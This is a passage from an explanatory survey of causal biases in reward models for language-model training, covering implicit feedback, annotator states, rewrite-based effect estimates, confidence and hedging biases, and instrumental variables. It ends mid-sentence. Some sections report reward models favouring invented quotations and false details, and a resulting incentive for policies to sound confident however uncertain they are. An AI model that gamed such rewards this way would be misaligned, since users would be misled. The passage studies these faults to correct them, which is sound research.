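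Clicks and copies have a further problem, which is that nobody can un-copy an answer. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) assume that a user copies an answer only if the user likes it and is also inclined to act. An uncopied answer may come from a satisfied user who had no use for a copy. Their method, ImplicitRM, estimates the probability of liking, p, and the probability of acting, t, and works out how likely it is that the user liked an uncopied answer:

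p(1 − t) / (1 − pt).

Suppose 60% of users like an answer, and users copy only answers they like. If they copy 90% of the factual answers they like, there is only a 13% chance that a user who didn't copy the answer liked it. If they copy 5% of what they like in casual conversation, the chance is 59%, so we learn almost nothing from the missing copy.

Wang, Yang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on three datasets of explicit ratings, from which they simulated copying. It explained 31% to 79% of the variance in the true labels, depending on the dataset, compared with 12% to 55% for a model that counted every uncopied answer as disliked. But in these simulations, the chance that a user copied an answer depended only on whether it was good. Real users may copy a good recipe but not a good condolence message, the pattern that motivated the method.

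It is also doubtful that copy data can identify how many users like an answer. The copy rate is only the product of the share of users who like the answer and the share of those who copy it. A copy rate of 30% could mean that 60% of users like the answer and half of those copy it, or that 30% like it and all of those copy it. The proof that ImplicitRM is unbiased assumes that its estimates of the group probabilities are correct. It also assumes that, among people who read the same text, those who like it are no more inclined to act than those who don't. A developer could check both assumptions by asking a random sample of users whether they liked what they read.

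Outside circumstances can distort feedback too. On the question-and-answer site Academia Stack Exchange, answers posted on Mondays receive higher scores than those posted on Fridays, probably because more people are reading. Loghmani (2025), in *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data*, added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every Monday answer and trained a language model on the result. After ordinary fine-tuning, 13.7% of the model's answers contained "Happy", close to the one in seven we would expect. Direct preference optimisation towards the higher-scoring answers raised this to 21.2%. Comparing two answers to the same question cancels any effect that depends only on the prompt, but it does not cancel the effect of the day, because the answers are often posted on different days.

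Loghmani's correction, DeconfoundLM, removes the estimated effect of known confounders from the reward before the language model trains on it. In simulations, it helped models learn which properties of a text caused better outcomes. On Stack Exchange, the confounder would be the weekday. Loghmani also gives the example of property-rental listings with "affordable" in the title, which attract more bookings largely because they are cheap. A model trained on the raw bookings might call a luxury riverside house affordable.

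The correction requires that somebody has thought of the confounder and recorded it. The database includes price, but probably not the owner's reputation among local travel agents. Subtraction can also remove too much. If the best writers on Stack Exchange post on Mondays, a simple comparison of weekdays includes their skill in the Monday effect, and subtracting that effect removes reward their answers earned. The developer therefore has to hold answer quality fixed when estimating the weekday's effect, which is difficult when quality is what the developer wanted to learn.

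### Distress and other passing states

Even paid evaluators with randomly assigned prompts can differ in their frame of mind, and what happens to them before they judge can alter the labels. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), priming people's beliefs about an agent's capabilities significantly changed their preferences about its behaviour.

A 2026 hypothesis is that distress systematically shifts evaluators' preferences. People who spend hours reading about violence or abuse might come to prefer, say, warmer or more cautious answers. If many evaluators work under the same conditions, their preferences would shift in the same direction, and averaging over more of them would not remove the shift. The proposal includes five predictions and an audit plan, but no evidence yet that distress has affected any model's training data.

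The mechanism is plausible, and the way companies organise annotation could make it worse. If one team handles all the disturbing prompts, the evaluators' distress is correlated with those prompts and becomes a confounder. Distress still affects the labels when every evaluator gets a random mixture of prompts, but its effect is no longer concentrated on one topic.

Ordinary quality checks would probably miss the effect of an evaluator's emotional state. In *It's Up to Interpretation*, language models acting as annotators in different emotional states gave divergent preferences, and standard measures of agreement could not distinguish this divergence from random noise. Because the annotators were not people, the result doesn't show how strongly human moods affect labels, but the limitation of agreement measures doesn't depend on that. If distress shifts every annotator's preferences equally,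 agreement may even rise.

A fairly simple experiment could settle this. A random half of the evaluators would start with a batch of the disturbing material that their job already includes, while the others started with neutral material. Both groups would then judge the same ordinary pairs. Any difference beyond chance would be the effect of the earlier batch. To separate distress from fatigue, the two batches would need to be equally long and difficult.

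### Labels without a stable preference behind them

Some evaluators may have no preference to distort. Political scientists have known since the 1960s that people asked the same survey question months apart often give unrelated answers, and call these answers non-attitudes. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) argues that many labels reflect non-attitudes, or preferences that people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

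Their evidence comes from ratings on a scale of 0 to 100, not from pairwise choices. They looked for cases where the same person had rated nearly the same thing twice, and counted a difference of 15 points or more as inconsistent. They found inconsistent ratings in 136 of 683 cases (20%) in PRISM and 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. One PRISM participant rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A PluriHarms participant gave 100 to one request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to another with much the same meaning.

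The PRISM figures are hard to reconcile. Ghafouri and colleagues report an average difference of 23.7 points over all 683 cases. If 80% of the cases differ by less than 15 points, the other 20%, the inconsistent ones, would have to differ by at least 58 points on average. But the 44 inconsistent cases with identical prompts, responses and models differed by an average of only 35. The raw counts seem safer to rely on.

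Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. The 44 cases were repeats selected for being inconsistent, so the 57% share of non-attitudes doesn't apply to labels in general. The inconsistencies may also have other explanations. PRISM participants rated several models' answers side by side, so a friendly greeting might get 100 next to a broken reply and 50 next to a better greeting. Someone who rates everything lower on a bad day would give inconsistent scores but could still make the same choice between two answers, because both scores would fall by the same amount.

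In PluriHarms, wording is a more likely cause. Three pairs of prompts had the same meaning in different words, and 16.7% of the ratings on these pairs differed by more than 30 points. But three pairs are very few, and the researchers judged them equivalent by reading them.

Annotators with below-median inconsistency rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful than the rest did, and filtering out the highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards leniency and does not average out.

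The measure itself may produce part of this effect. Someone who rates every prompt between 90 and 100 can never be inconsistent by 15 points, while someone who uses the middle of the scale easily can. If more people cluster near the top than near the bottom, filtering for consistency will select strict raters whether or not their judgments are better. Removing the same number of people at random would also change some close verdicts, so the 18.6% should be compared with the result of random removal. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces better reward models.

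How much unstable labels harm a reward model depends on what the instability correlates with. Suppose 80% of evaluators with a settled view prefer answer A, and 30% of all labels are coin tosses. Then 71% of the labels favor A, and its lead in reward shrinks from 1.39 to 0.90, though A still ranks first. This shrinkage is misleading when it varies by topic, because contested moral questions would then seem to matter less than questions of grammar. If the unsettled evaluators also tend to choose whichever answer is listed first or sounds more confident, their labels add a bias that more data won't remove.

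Developers can measure evaluators' consistency by showing them a small share of the pairs again some days later, with the two answers in reverse order. When one answer is clearly better, most people should repeat their choice. Frequent reversals on one topic are a reason to rewrite the question or offer a "no preference" option before paying for more labels. Repetition will not catch everything, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. A person who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" may choose consistently but still answer a different question from the one the developer asked.

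## Test what the trained reward model rewards

A reward model is much easier to experiment on than a person, because it can score a million texts and gives identical texts identical scores. To learn how an attribute affects the score, a developer only has to compare the scores of an answer with the attribute and an otherwise identical answer without it, but such pairs are hard to write.

### Comparing averages

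The cheapest test uses answers that already exist. Someone labels each answer for an attribute, such as confident wording, and computes

average score of answers with the attribute − average score of answers without it.

This difference is affected by the confounding in the answers. In the worked example, the ideal score does not depend on confidence, but the more confident half of the answers still scores about 0.8 points higher on average if accuracy and confidence are both normally distributed.

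The result also depends on which answers the developer tests. The same reward model would show a difference of only 0.16 on answers from the second language model in the earlier example, whose accuracy and confidence correlate at 0.1 instead of 0.5.

### Rewriting an answer twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, estimate the causal effect instead. The name stands for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator. The quantity they want is

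average of R(x, y with the attribute) − R(x, y without it),

where R is the score, x the prompt, and the two versions of the answer y are otherwise the same. Only one version exists, so they ask a language model, GPT-4o, to write the other and change nothing else. But GPT-4o does change other things.

One example from Reber and colleagues is a film review full of typos that begins "It wsa great to see". The attribute they test is whether the review starts with a vowel, which should not matter. The original scores −7.6. When GPT-4o is asked for a version that starts with a consonant, it begins with "Great to see" but also corrects the typos, and the score rises to −5.6. Comparing these two texts suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points. Reber and colleagues then have GPT-4o rewrite the new text to start with a vowel again. The result begins "It was great to see", still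 has no typos, and also scores −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect from the opening vowel.

The method compares rewritten texts only with each other and never uses the original's score. Write Re(y, 1) for a rewrite that gives y the attribute and Re(y, 0) for one that removes it. The estimated effect for one answer is

- R(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(x, Re(y, 0)) if the original had the attribute
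- R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) if it did not.

The average over all answers estimates the average effect. Separate averages for rude and polite answers are also worth reporting, because adding politeness to a rude answer may raise the reward more than removing it from a polite answer lowers it.

### When side effects cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased under two conditions. First, the side effects of rewriting follow the same distribution whether the rewriter adds the attribute or removes it. Second, the score is a sum,

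R = f(prompt, attribute, properties that rewriting leaves alone) + g(prompt, properties that rewriting may change).

Both rewritten texts then have the same expected value of g, so g cancels in the difference, leaving only the attribute's effect on f. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and Reber and colleagues present the theorem mainly as evidence that imperfect rewrites can work.

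Typos satisfy the first condition because GPT-4o corrects them in both directions, but an attribute that changes with the direction of the rewrite violates it. Reber and colleagues' sentiment examples, scored with the reward model ArmoRM, include both cases. In one example, the original answer asks the user to clarify what "task rabbit" means. The positive rewrite explains the service instead, and so does the negative rewrite of that text. The original and the positive rewrite differ by 0.031 points, mostly because only the rewrite answers the question. The two rewrites differ by 0.014 points.

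In another example, the original text lists what a degree in criminal justice can do for a graduate. The negative rewrite says what the degree cannot do, and the second rewrite restores the original meaning. The three texts score 0.107, 0.039 and 0.109, respectively. RATE counts the 0.070 difference between the two rewrites as an effect of sentiment, although the factual claim also reversed. The same error occurs if a rewriter drops a caveat whenever it makes an answer more confident and restores it whenever it makes the answer less confident, and a third or fourth rewrite would not correct it.

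The proof also holds only if the second rewrite has the same kind of side effects as the first. If each rewrite instead adds polish worth d points, the extra polish in the twice-rewritten text raises the estimate by d for answers that originally had the attribute and lowers it by d for the others. These errors cancel in the overall average if the two groups are equally large, but if 80% of the answers had the attribute, the average is too high by 0.6d. A gap between the two groups' averages can therefore come from the rewriter instead of the reward model.

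If the score is not a sum of separate effects, RATE measures the attribute's effect in text that GPT-4o has tidied. For example, a reward model might give credit for detail only when the text is free of errors, and the estimate would then be too high for messier answers.

The instructions to the rewriter matter as much as the formula. When an answer was itself a question, GPT-4o often answered it instead of rewriting it, until Reber and colleagues told it not to. Some texts also have no meaningful opposite. After two sentiment rewrites, a neutral question about folding clothes became a question about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses separate instructions for each direction. The rewriter makes an answer vague by touching on many aspects briefly, and makes it precise again by expanding on the most relevant aspect at about the same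 length. This controls for length, but breadth changes along with vagueness, so the test cannot separate their effects on the score.

### Checking the method where the answer is known

To validate RATE, Reber and colleagues built datasets in which they knew roughly what the effect should be. They then strengthened a misleading correlation to see whether the estimate changed.

In the first dataset, film reviews that start with a vowel had added typos, and the others did not. As the share of misspelled words grew, the estimated effect of starting with a vowel became more negative in both the comparison of averages and the comparison of originals with single rewrites, while the RATE estimate stayed near zero.

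The second test replaced the reward model with a classifier that detects positive sentiment, whose scores should depend little on length. Using about 9,100 reviews, Reber and colleagues raised the share of positive reviews that were long from 50% to 100%, and lowered the share of negative reviews that were long to match. The estimate from comparing averages closely followed the resulting correlation between length and sentiment. Estimates from single rewrites were near zero but drifted downwards, while RATE's estimates did not drift. One rewrite therefore removed most of the error, and the second mattered much less than it did with typos.

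The third test used 5,148 answers from HelpSteer and strengthened the correlation between helpfulness and complexity until every helpful answer was complex. Helpfulness should raise the score by the same amount however strong the correlation is. The RATE estimate stayed nearly constant, while the naive estimate grew with the correlation. The true size of the effect was unknown, so this test shows that the RATE estimate is stable but cannot show that it is correct.

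A developer can repeat this check with any attribute. If the estimate changes when the developer resamples the test set to strengthen a suspected correlation, the side effects are not cancelling. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost only about $60 in 2024.

On real reward models, the naive method gave much larger effect estimates than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues conclude that much of the reported length bias may come from how people measured it. They also compared the reward model FsfairX with an NCSOFT model meant to correct FsfairX's biases, including its length bias. The improvement on length was smaller under RATE than it first appeared, and the correction may have introduced a penalty on complexity.

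Developers should test the intended quality in the same way as the suspected biases, because a reward model can ignore length and politeness and still fail to reward accuracy. For mathematics, Yang and colleagues change only the final boxed answer, from correct to wrong or the reverse, and record how often the score moves in the right direction. A wrong answer swapped in this way also contradicts the working above it, so the score may fall only because the model penalizes the contradiction. Putting the correct answer below faulty working is the harder test, since the score has to rise despite the contradiction.

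### Confidence with the answer held fixed

Stated confidence can be tested without a rewriter. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models in which one answer of each pair is the better one. They added an instruction that asks for a confidence score from 0 to 10, and appended a line with a random score to each answer. A high score was between 7 and 10, and a low one between 0 and 3. They then compared

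- the original pairs, with no confidence scores
- the better answer with a low score against the worse answer with a high one
- two copies of the better answer, one with a high score and one with a low one
- two copies of the worse answer, again with a high and a low score.

ArmoRM consistently gave the higher reward to the copy with the higher confidence score, whether the answer was the better or worse one. So did the implicit reward of Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a language model trained with direct preference optimisation. When the worse answer had the high score, both models chose it much more often than in the original pairs.

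A preference for the high confidence score on the better answer is weak evidence of a fault, because high confidence is justified when the answer is good. The worse answer provides a stronger test. A well-calibrated reward model should prefer the low score there, but these models preferred the high one. Nothing else in the text changed, so side effects cannot explain the result. But few people end an answer with "Confidence: 9", and a reward model might respond differently to this line than to confident prose.

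Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, used ordinary wording and newer models. On questions from four benchmarks, they tested each answer with two openings, "The answer is" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". A reward model that can distinguish correct from wrong answers should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong one. The table shows two ways in which five reward models departed from this order. The last column covers pairs of a correct answer and a direct wrong one, and shows how much the share won by the correct answer fell when it was hedged.

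| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats direct wrong answer, MMLU | The same, PlausibleQA | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged, four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 37.6% | 31.2% | 9.4 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 2.9% | 6.0% | 30.6 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 6.1% | 23.9% | 23.1 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 28.3% | 62.6% | 22.6 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 2.4% | 8.3% | 27.1 points |

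The average loss is 22.6 points. Skywork-Llama-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time, almost never scored the hedged wrong answer higher. DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, looks better mainly because its rankings are closer to chance.

The penalty for hedging also doesn't depend much on whether the reward model can identify the correct answer. On MMLU questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the direct version of the correct answer above the hedged version 99.7% of the time when it ranked the plain answers correctly, and 98.6% of the time when it ranked them incorrectly.

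Fein and colleagues also repeated Leng and colleagues' test with the words "low", "medium" and "high" in place of numbers, because some models favoured particular numbers. They measured the rank correlation between the confidence level a reward model scored highest and whether it had picked the correct answer. The correlation ranged from 0.00 for DeBERTa to 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Skywork-Llama-8B therefore made the best use of explicit confidence labels, even though it had one of the largest penalties on hedging. A single figure for "confidence bias" would hide this difference.

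It may be more accurate to call this a bias against doubt. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes earlier work in which reward models scored plain statements highest, emphatically certain ones lower, and hedged ones lowest. If that holds generally, deleting "probably" from an answer would raise its score, but adding "definitely" would not. Both findings resemble people's tendency to overlook errors in assertive answers, but a test on the reward model alone cannot show whether the penalty for hedging came from the evaluators' taste, differences in accuracy that the model could not detect, or something else.

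Other biases have changed direction over time. Fein and colleagues used a language model to make correct solutions to school mathematics problems two to three times longer. DeBERTa scored the correct solution above an incorrect one 49.5% of the time when the correct one was concise and 83.7% when it was verbose. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the figure fell from 81.2% to 56.2%. Fein and colleagues suggest that efforts to remove a preference for length overshot. Part of the fall could be a side effect of the rewriting, though, because the verbose solutions were rewritten and the incorrect ones were not.

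To test whether the reward models favored agreement with the user, they changed the prompt and kept the answers fixed. They used only questions that the reward model got right on its own, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models scored the user's wrong answer highest in 24% to 63% of cases.

### Searching for biases nobody has listed

All of these tests start from an attribute that someone already suspected. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) instead had language models propose the attributes, and searched for biases in Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (Skywork-Llama-8B above). They count an attribute as a bias if adding it raises the reward on average but the language model they use as a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, chooses the version with the attribute less than half the time.

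The search runs separately for each of 20 topics, such as conspiracy theories or Python debugging:

1. Language models write prompts on the topic, and six other models of different sizes answer them.
2. The reward model scores the answers. A language model reads several answers to the same prompt with their scores and proposes features that are more common in the high-scoring ones.
3. A rewriter adds each feature to existing answers with as few other changes as possible. The reward model and the judge then compare the versions.
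4. The search keeps the features with the best combination of high reward and low approval from the judge. A language model proposes variations on them, and the process repeats from the third step.
5. The survivors go through stricter tests on new prompts with three different rewriters. The researchers remove duplicates and anything they do not consider undesirable, and evaluate the rest once more on prompts that no earlier step used.

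Seventeen candidates from seven topics reached the last test. For ten of them, the rise in reward and the judge's disapproval were both statistically significant. These are five of the ten, with the range across the three rewriters.

| Added feature | Topic | Change in reward | How often the judge chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsourced quotation from a named official or agency | Made-up events | +1.10 to +1.29 | 8–18% |
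| Claim to learn continuously from interactions | The model's consciousness | +0.57 to +0.95 | 11–12% |
| Three spaces between words | Politics | +1.00 to +1.27 | 2% |
| Advice to see a mental health professional if distressed | Conspiracy theories | +2.46 to +3.20 | 17–26% |
| Common mistakes that lead to discovery | Unethical behaviour | +0.12 to +1.87 | 21–57% |

The quotations are made up. In one example, a model was asked whether an update had secretly enabled a feature in a video game, and it answered that it could not verify this. The rewritten version added a quoted denial from the game's developer. On average, such additions raised the reward. Wang and colleagues then tested a broader feature of their own, specific false details about the fictitious event. Adding these details raised the reward by 2.52 points on average, but the judge preferred the answer with them in only 16% of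 pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 2.52-point lead means that 93% of evaluators would be expected to prefer that answer.

The triple-space finding shows why repeated variation helps. The search began with typographical errors, which lowered the reward, then moved to repeated words, which lowered it further, and then to extra spaces, which raised it. The effect depends strongly on the topic. Triple spaces raised the reward by 2.37 points for answers about conspiracy theories and lowered it by 3.68 points for workplace emails. The average effect over all 20 topics is only 0.07 points, so a test on mixed prompts would have missed it.

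The judge is the weakest part of the method. Wang and colleagues use it in place of people and argue that any reader would find their printed examples plainly worse. That is convincing for triple spaces and invented quotations, but less so for the advice to see a mental health professional. This advice is patronising in reply to a question about a dead rapper, but it might be sensible for someone frightened of a shadow government. In such a case, the disagreement could reflect the judge's preferences as much as a fault in the reward model.

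The search looks for cases where the judge and the reward model disagree, so it cannot find a bias they share. If the two learned from similar preference data, both may well give higher scores to confident wording or familiar phrasing. A longer search or a more capable judge would not necessarily fix this, but human judgements of a random sample of the rejected candidates would at least show how often it happens.

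The pairs have a weakness too, because Wang and colleagues saved money by comparing the rewritten answer with the original, which usually lacked the feature already. Only one answer in each pair was rewritten, so side effects of the rewriting can enter the estimate. Using three rewriters guards against the quirks of any one, but not against habits that all three share, such as correcting typos. A candidate counted as significant if results from two of the three rewriters supported it, and for the last row of the table, the third rewriter's effect was indistinguishable from zero.

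*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) tests explanations of reward scores in both directions. Given two answers to a prompt, a language model suggests behaviours that might explain why one scored higher. The method adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. It accepts the explanation only if adding the behaviour raises the score and removing it lowers the score. Across three reward models, 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's suggestions passed both tests, compared with 41% to 48% for a smaller model trained on the results of such tests. If irrelevant edits moved the score up and down equally often, a quarter of useless explanations would pass by chance. Fluent explanations of a reward score are therefore poor evidence until someone has tested them.

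He and colleagues also rely less on a judge's preferences. When they later build training pairs, they insert the suspected bias into an answer that people had already rejected, so the comparison reflects a human preference.

### Values from the base model

Some of what a reward model rewards comes from the language model it started as, rather than from the answers or the evaluators. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) shows that the choice of this base model affects the scores.

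Researchers gave reward models prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in the vocabulary as the answer. This covers every possible one-token reply, so the results don't depend on which answers someone chose to test. They then compared how the models ranked words for two kinds of value that psychologists distinguish. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as "freedom" and "success", and communion covers relationships, with words such as "love" and "family".

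Among ten leading reward models, those built on Meta's Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Google's Gemma, which ranked communion words higher. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma group, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama group. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing ever, so the models were not just favouring certain words.

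These ten models also differed in their preference data and training, either of which could have caused the gap. To isolate the base model, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on the same comparisons, with the same loss and settings. Both learned from the same evaluators' choices, so the evaluators cannot explain a difference between the two models.

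With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap was widest at the start of training, narrowed during the first third, and then stopped narrowing. In further runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another source, more data shrank the gap, and it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to mitigate it. Reward models that started from Alibaba's Qwen models still differed from both of the others after 100,000 comparisons. Christian and colleagues also found a large gap in a published pair of reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, but that training method deliberately preserves part of the base model, so the pair is weaker evidence about ordinary training.

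The gap began in the language models, before any reward training. Llama gave agency words a higher probability relative to Gemma, and Gemma gave a higher probability to communion words. The pretrained-only versions differed in the same way. The gap probably survives reward training because few comparisons in the data bear on whether love is greater than freedom. When the comparisons don't determine a score, training tends to leave it close to where the base model put it.

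Llama and Gemma differ in size, architecture, tokenizer and pretraining data, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these differences. Two reward models trained on the same choices disagree, so at least one must depart from what the evaluators would say, but the experiment has no human benchmark to show which one. One-word answers are also unusual, though earlier searches for high-scoring answers of several tokens gave similar results.

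Fein and colleagues report a related pattern in longer answers. Rewards correlated with how typical an answer was of a particular language model's writing, at about 0.1 on average and 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. Because this correlation comes from existing answers, it may partly reflect that some models write better answers. A more direct check is to train a second reward model from a different base on the same comparisons. If the two models reward an attribute differently, the comparisons did not determine how much to reward it.

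### Scores, people and policies

The same change can affect the reward model's score and human ratings differently. In the worked example, the score rose much more than the human rating. A developer has to show evaluators the same pairs to find out whether they would also choose the invented details that Skywork's model rewarded.

Reber et al. and Wang et al. both point out that the size of an effect on the score also does not reliably predict what a trained policy will do. Language models hardly ever put three spaces between words, so a policy may never encounter the reward for doing so during training. Hedged and direct answers, by contrast, are both common from the start. Lamparth et al. describe the resulting incentive for a policy to replace hedged answers with confident-sounding ones, however uncertain it is.

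## Collect data and train models that separate the causes

A developer who finds that a reward model scores confident wording too highly can change how people make the comparisons, add constructed pairs to the training set, or change the model itself. Which of these helps depends on the cause. In the worked example, the model gave confidence 0.7 points of credit. Evaluators' taste for confidence accounted for 0.2 of them, and the other 0.5 came from accuracy, which the model could not observe and so credited to confidence. Many proposed remedies address only one of these causes, but the papers that propose them seldom distinguish the two.

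### Let chance decide who judges what

Assigning prompts at random would have prevented the problem with the medical experts. When evaluators judge answers to prompts drawn at random from a common pool, rather than to their own, their traits no longer predict which prompts they see.

The remedy assumes that people judge answers to a stranger's question as they would judge answers to their own. This is doubtful, because Chatbot Arena's users and HH-RLHF's crowdworkers responded so differently to agreement. A sensible compromise is to have each person judge answers to some of their own prompts and to a random sample of other people's, and to record whether each prompt was their own.

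None of this changes the 0.7. Breaking the link between confidence and accuracy requires randomising confidence itself. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a rewriter raises or lowers each answer's confidence by one unit, leaving the content alone. The new confidence has variance 2, and a model that reads only confidence learns

0.2 + 0.5 / 2 = 0.45.

With shifts of three units it learns 0.25. Confidence now gets less of the credit for accuracy, but it still gets some because the original link between the two remains in the text. To get exactly 0.2, the developer has to compare the two versions of the same answer, which are equally accurate. Showing the versions to different evaluators, each next to the same third answer, is better because people who see them side by side may notice that only the tone differs and give it unusual weight.

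The causal claim now depends on the rewriter. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) distinguishes the effect of a property that readers perceive from the effect of assigning a text the label "confident", which may change other properties. Using a language model to generate the variants doesn't remove this difficulty. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) steer a model's internal features to produce texts that differ in a chosen respect. They still find significant bias in naive estimates, because the same text carries both the treatment and other information. They reduce the error by adjusting for that other information.

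A developer can also leave the answers as they are and choose which pairs to send out for labeling. Suppose fact-checkers find that the more confident answer is also the more accurate one in 700 of 1,000 pairs. If the developer keeps the 300 conflicting pairs and a random 300 of the others, confidence no longer predicts which answer is more accurate. This discards 400 pairs and requires a lot of fact-checking, but no rewriting. It balances only the causes that somebody checked, so the more confident answers might still be the clearer ones. It also balances which answer is more accurate but not by how much. If the accuracy gaps are larger in pairs where the more confident answer is also the more accurate one, the learned reward will still attribute some of the effect of accuracy to confidence.

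No published trial seems to have collected preferences this way for a language model. The closest evidence is the UltraFeedback experiment by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, in which the less the two properties correlated in training, the better reward models did on reversed pairs.

### Ask evaluators for their reasons

A preference label contains at most one bit of information, but a few words from the evaluator could add the reason for the preference. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) built ReCouPLe on this idea in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*. They tested it on simulated robot arms that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red in some tasks and always blue in others, so within any one task colour predicted the preference as well as size did. The reason given for each comparison was that the cube is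 larger.

ReCouPLe represents each robot run as a vector φ. A fixed language model turns the task description into a vector θ and the reason into a vector ψ, and the reward is the inner product of φ and θ. Training then goes as follows:

1. Split φ into a part that points along ψ and a part at right angles to it. The reward splits into two corresponding amounts.
2. Apply the Bradley-Terry loss to the first amount alone, so that the stated reason has to explain the choice.
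3. Penalise any difference between the two runs in the second amount, so that nothing unrelated to the reason can explain it.
4. Cap the first amount's share of the total, which stops the whole reward from collapsing into it.

A looser variant drops the third step and instead requires the first amount to differ more than the second. Hwang and colleagues then swapped the colours and tested the reward models again. These are the accuracies for picking up the larger cube when the models took camera images as input.

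| Training | Two tasks | Four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, picking task only | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Ordinary, all tasks together | 16.7% | 53.3% |
| ReCouPLe, strict variant | 70.7% | 96.0% |

The second row shows that varied data can partly separate the causes without any reasons, since colour was related to preference differently in different tasks. But adding reasons helped a great deal, even when only some comparisons had them. In a version without camera images, accuracy on the same task rose from 54.0% to 82.0% when every comparison had a reason, and still reached 78.3% when only a quarter did. However, with four tasks and no images, the strict variant did slightly worse than ordinary joint training at pulling the cube, 86.0% against 90.7%.

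In these experiments, a program derived every reason from the true reward, so the reasons were always honest and relevant. Human reasons are less dependable. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 50 annotators compared AI-written texts and the researchers secretly swapped four of each person's choices. Thirty-nine annotators noticed none of the swaps. When asked to justify a choice they had not made, some people gave reasons that fitted the swapped text, and others gave reasons that fitted the text they had picked.

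Honest reasons can also mislead. An evaluator persuaded by a confident tone will probably write "more accurate" and believe it, and ReCouPLe would then attribute the choice to accuracy instead of tone. Stated reasons can help when a model attributes preferences to the wrong cause, but they may hide the evaluators' own taste.

### Borrow an experiment: instrumental variables

When economists cannot randomise a cause, they look for something that nudges it. They call such a variable an instrument, and Rawat gives the two conditions it must meet. Relevance means that the instrument shifts the cause. Exclusion means that it affects the outcome through that cause and no other channel. The instrument must also be unrelated to the hidden causes, which a coin toss guarantees. For an instrument with two values, the effect is

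(difference in average outcome) / (difference in average cause).

Rawat's example is the effect of intensive care on newborns. Doctors admit the sickest babies, so comparing admitted babies with the rest makes intensive care look harmful. Travel time to the hospital influences referrals, so it could serve as an instrument, provided it affects a baby's health only through admission. If families who live far away are also poorer, the estimate will include some of the effect of poverty.

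It is far easier to show with data that an instrument is relevant than that exclusion holds. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of 129,000 stroke patients, used each hospital's rate of anticoagulant treatment as an instrument. The instrument was extremely relevant, with an F-statistic of 515.6 against the usual rule-of-thumb minimum of 10. But 10 of 28 checks found imbalances, a sign that hospitals with a high rate also differed in other practices that affect recovery. The study therefore treats its instrumental estimate as uninterpretable.

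Fokoué's *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* proposes instrumental variables as a remedy for reward hacking. It suggests randomly assigning a template that constrains an answer's format independently of its content, in order to estimate how much people value true quality. The proposal is one paragraph long and has no experiment, and the example doesn't work. People can see the format and may like it, so the template can affect the rating without changing quality, and exclusion fails. If the template leaves content alone, it doesn't shift quality either, so relevance fails too. Such a template could be a decent instrument for estimating the effect of format instead of quality.

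Randomizing tone seems more promising. A hidden instruction, assigned by coin flip, could ask the model to sound either confident or cautious. If, for example, average confidence differs by two units between the groups and each unit adds 0.2 to the rating, average ratings differ by 0.4. The ratio, 0.4 / 2 = 0.2, recovers the effect of confidence without the extra 0.5 that was due to accuracy.

Now suppose the cautious instruction also raises refusals by 20 percentage points, about as much as the cautious preamble did in Hosking and colleagues' experiment, and that a refusal costs 3 points. The groups then differ by a further 0.6, and the ratio becomes

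(0.4 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.5.

The estimate is two and a half times too large, even though the coin was fair and the instrument is still highly relevant. More data will make the estimate more precise but won't correct this error. Dropping the refusals introduces another error, because the remaining cautious answers may be to easier questions. If that makes them more accurate by 0.3 units, the difference in ratings shrinks to 0.1 and the estimate to 0.05.

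A second instrument can rescue the estimate. Imagine another randomised instruction, always to attempt an answer, that cuts refusals by 10 points, raises confidence by 0.1 and raises ratings by 0.32. With c for the effect of confidence and k for the cost of a refusal, the two instructions give

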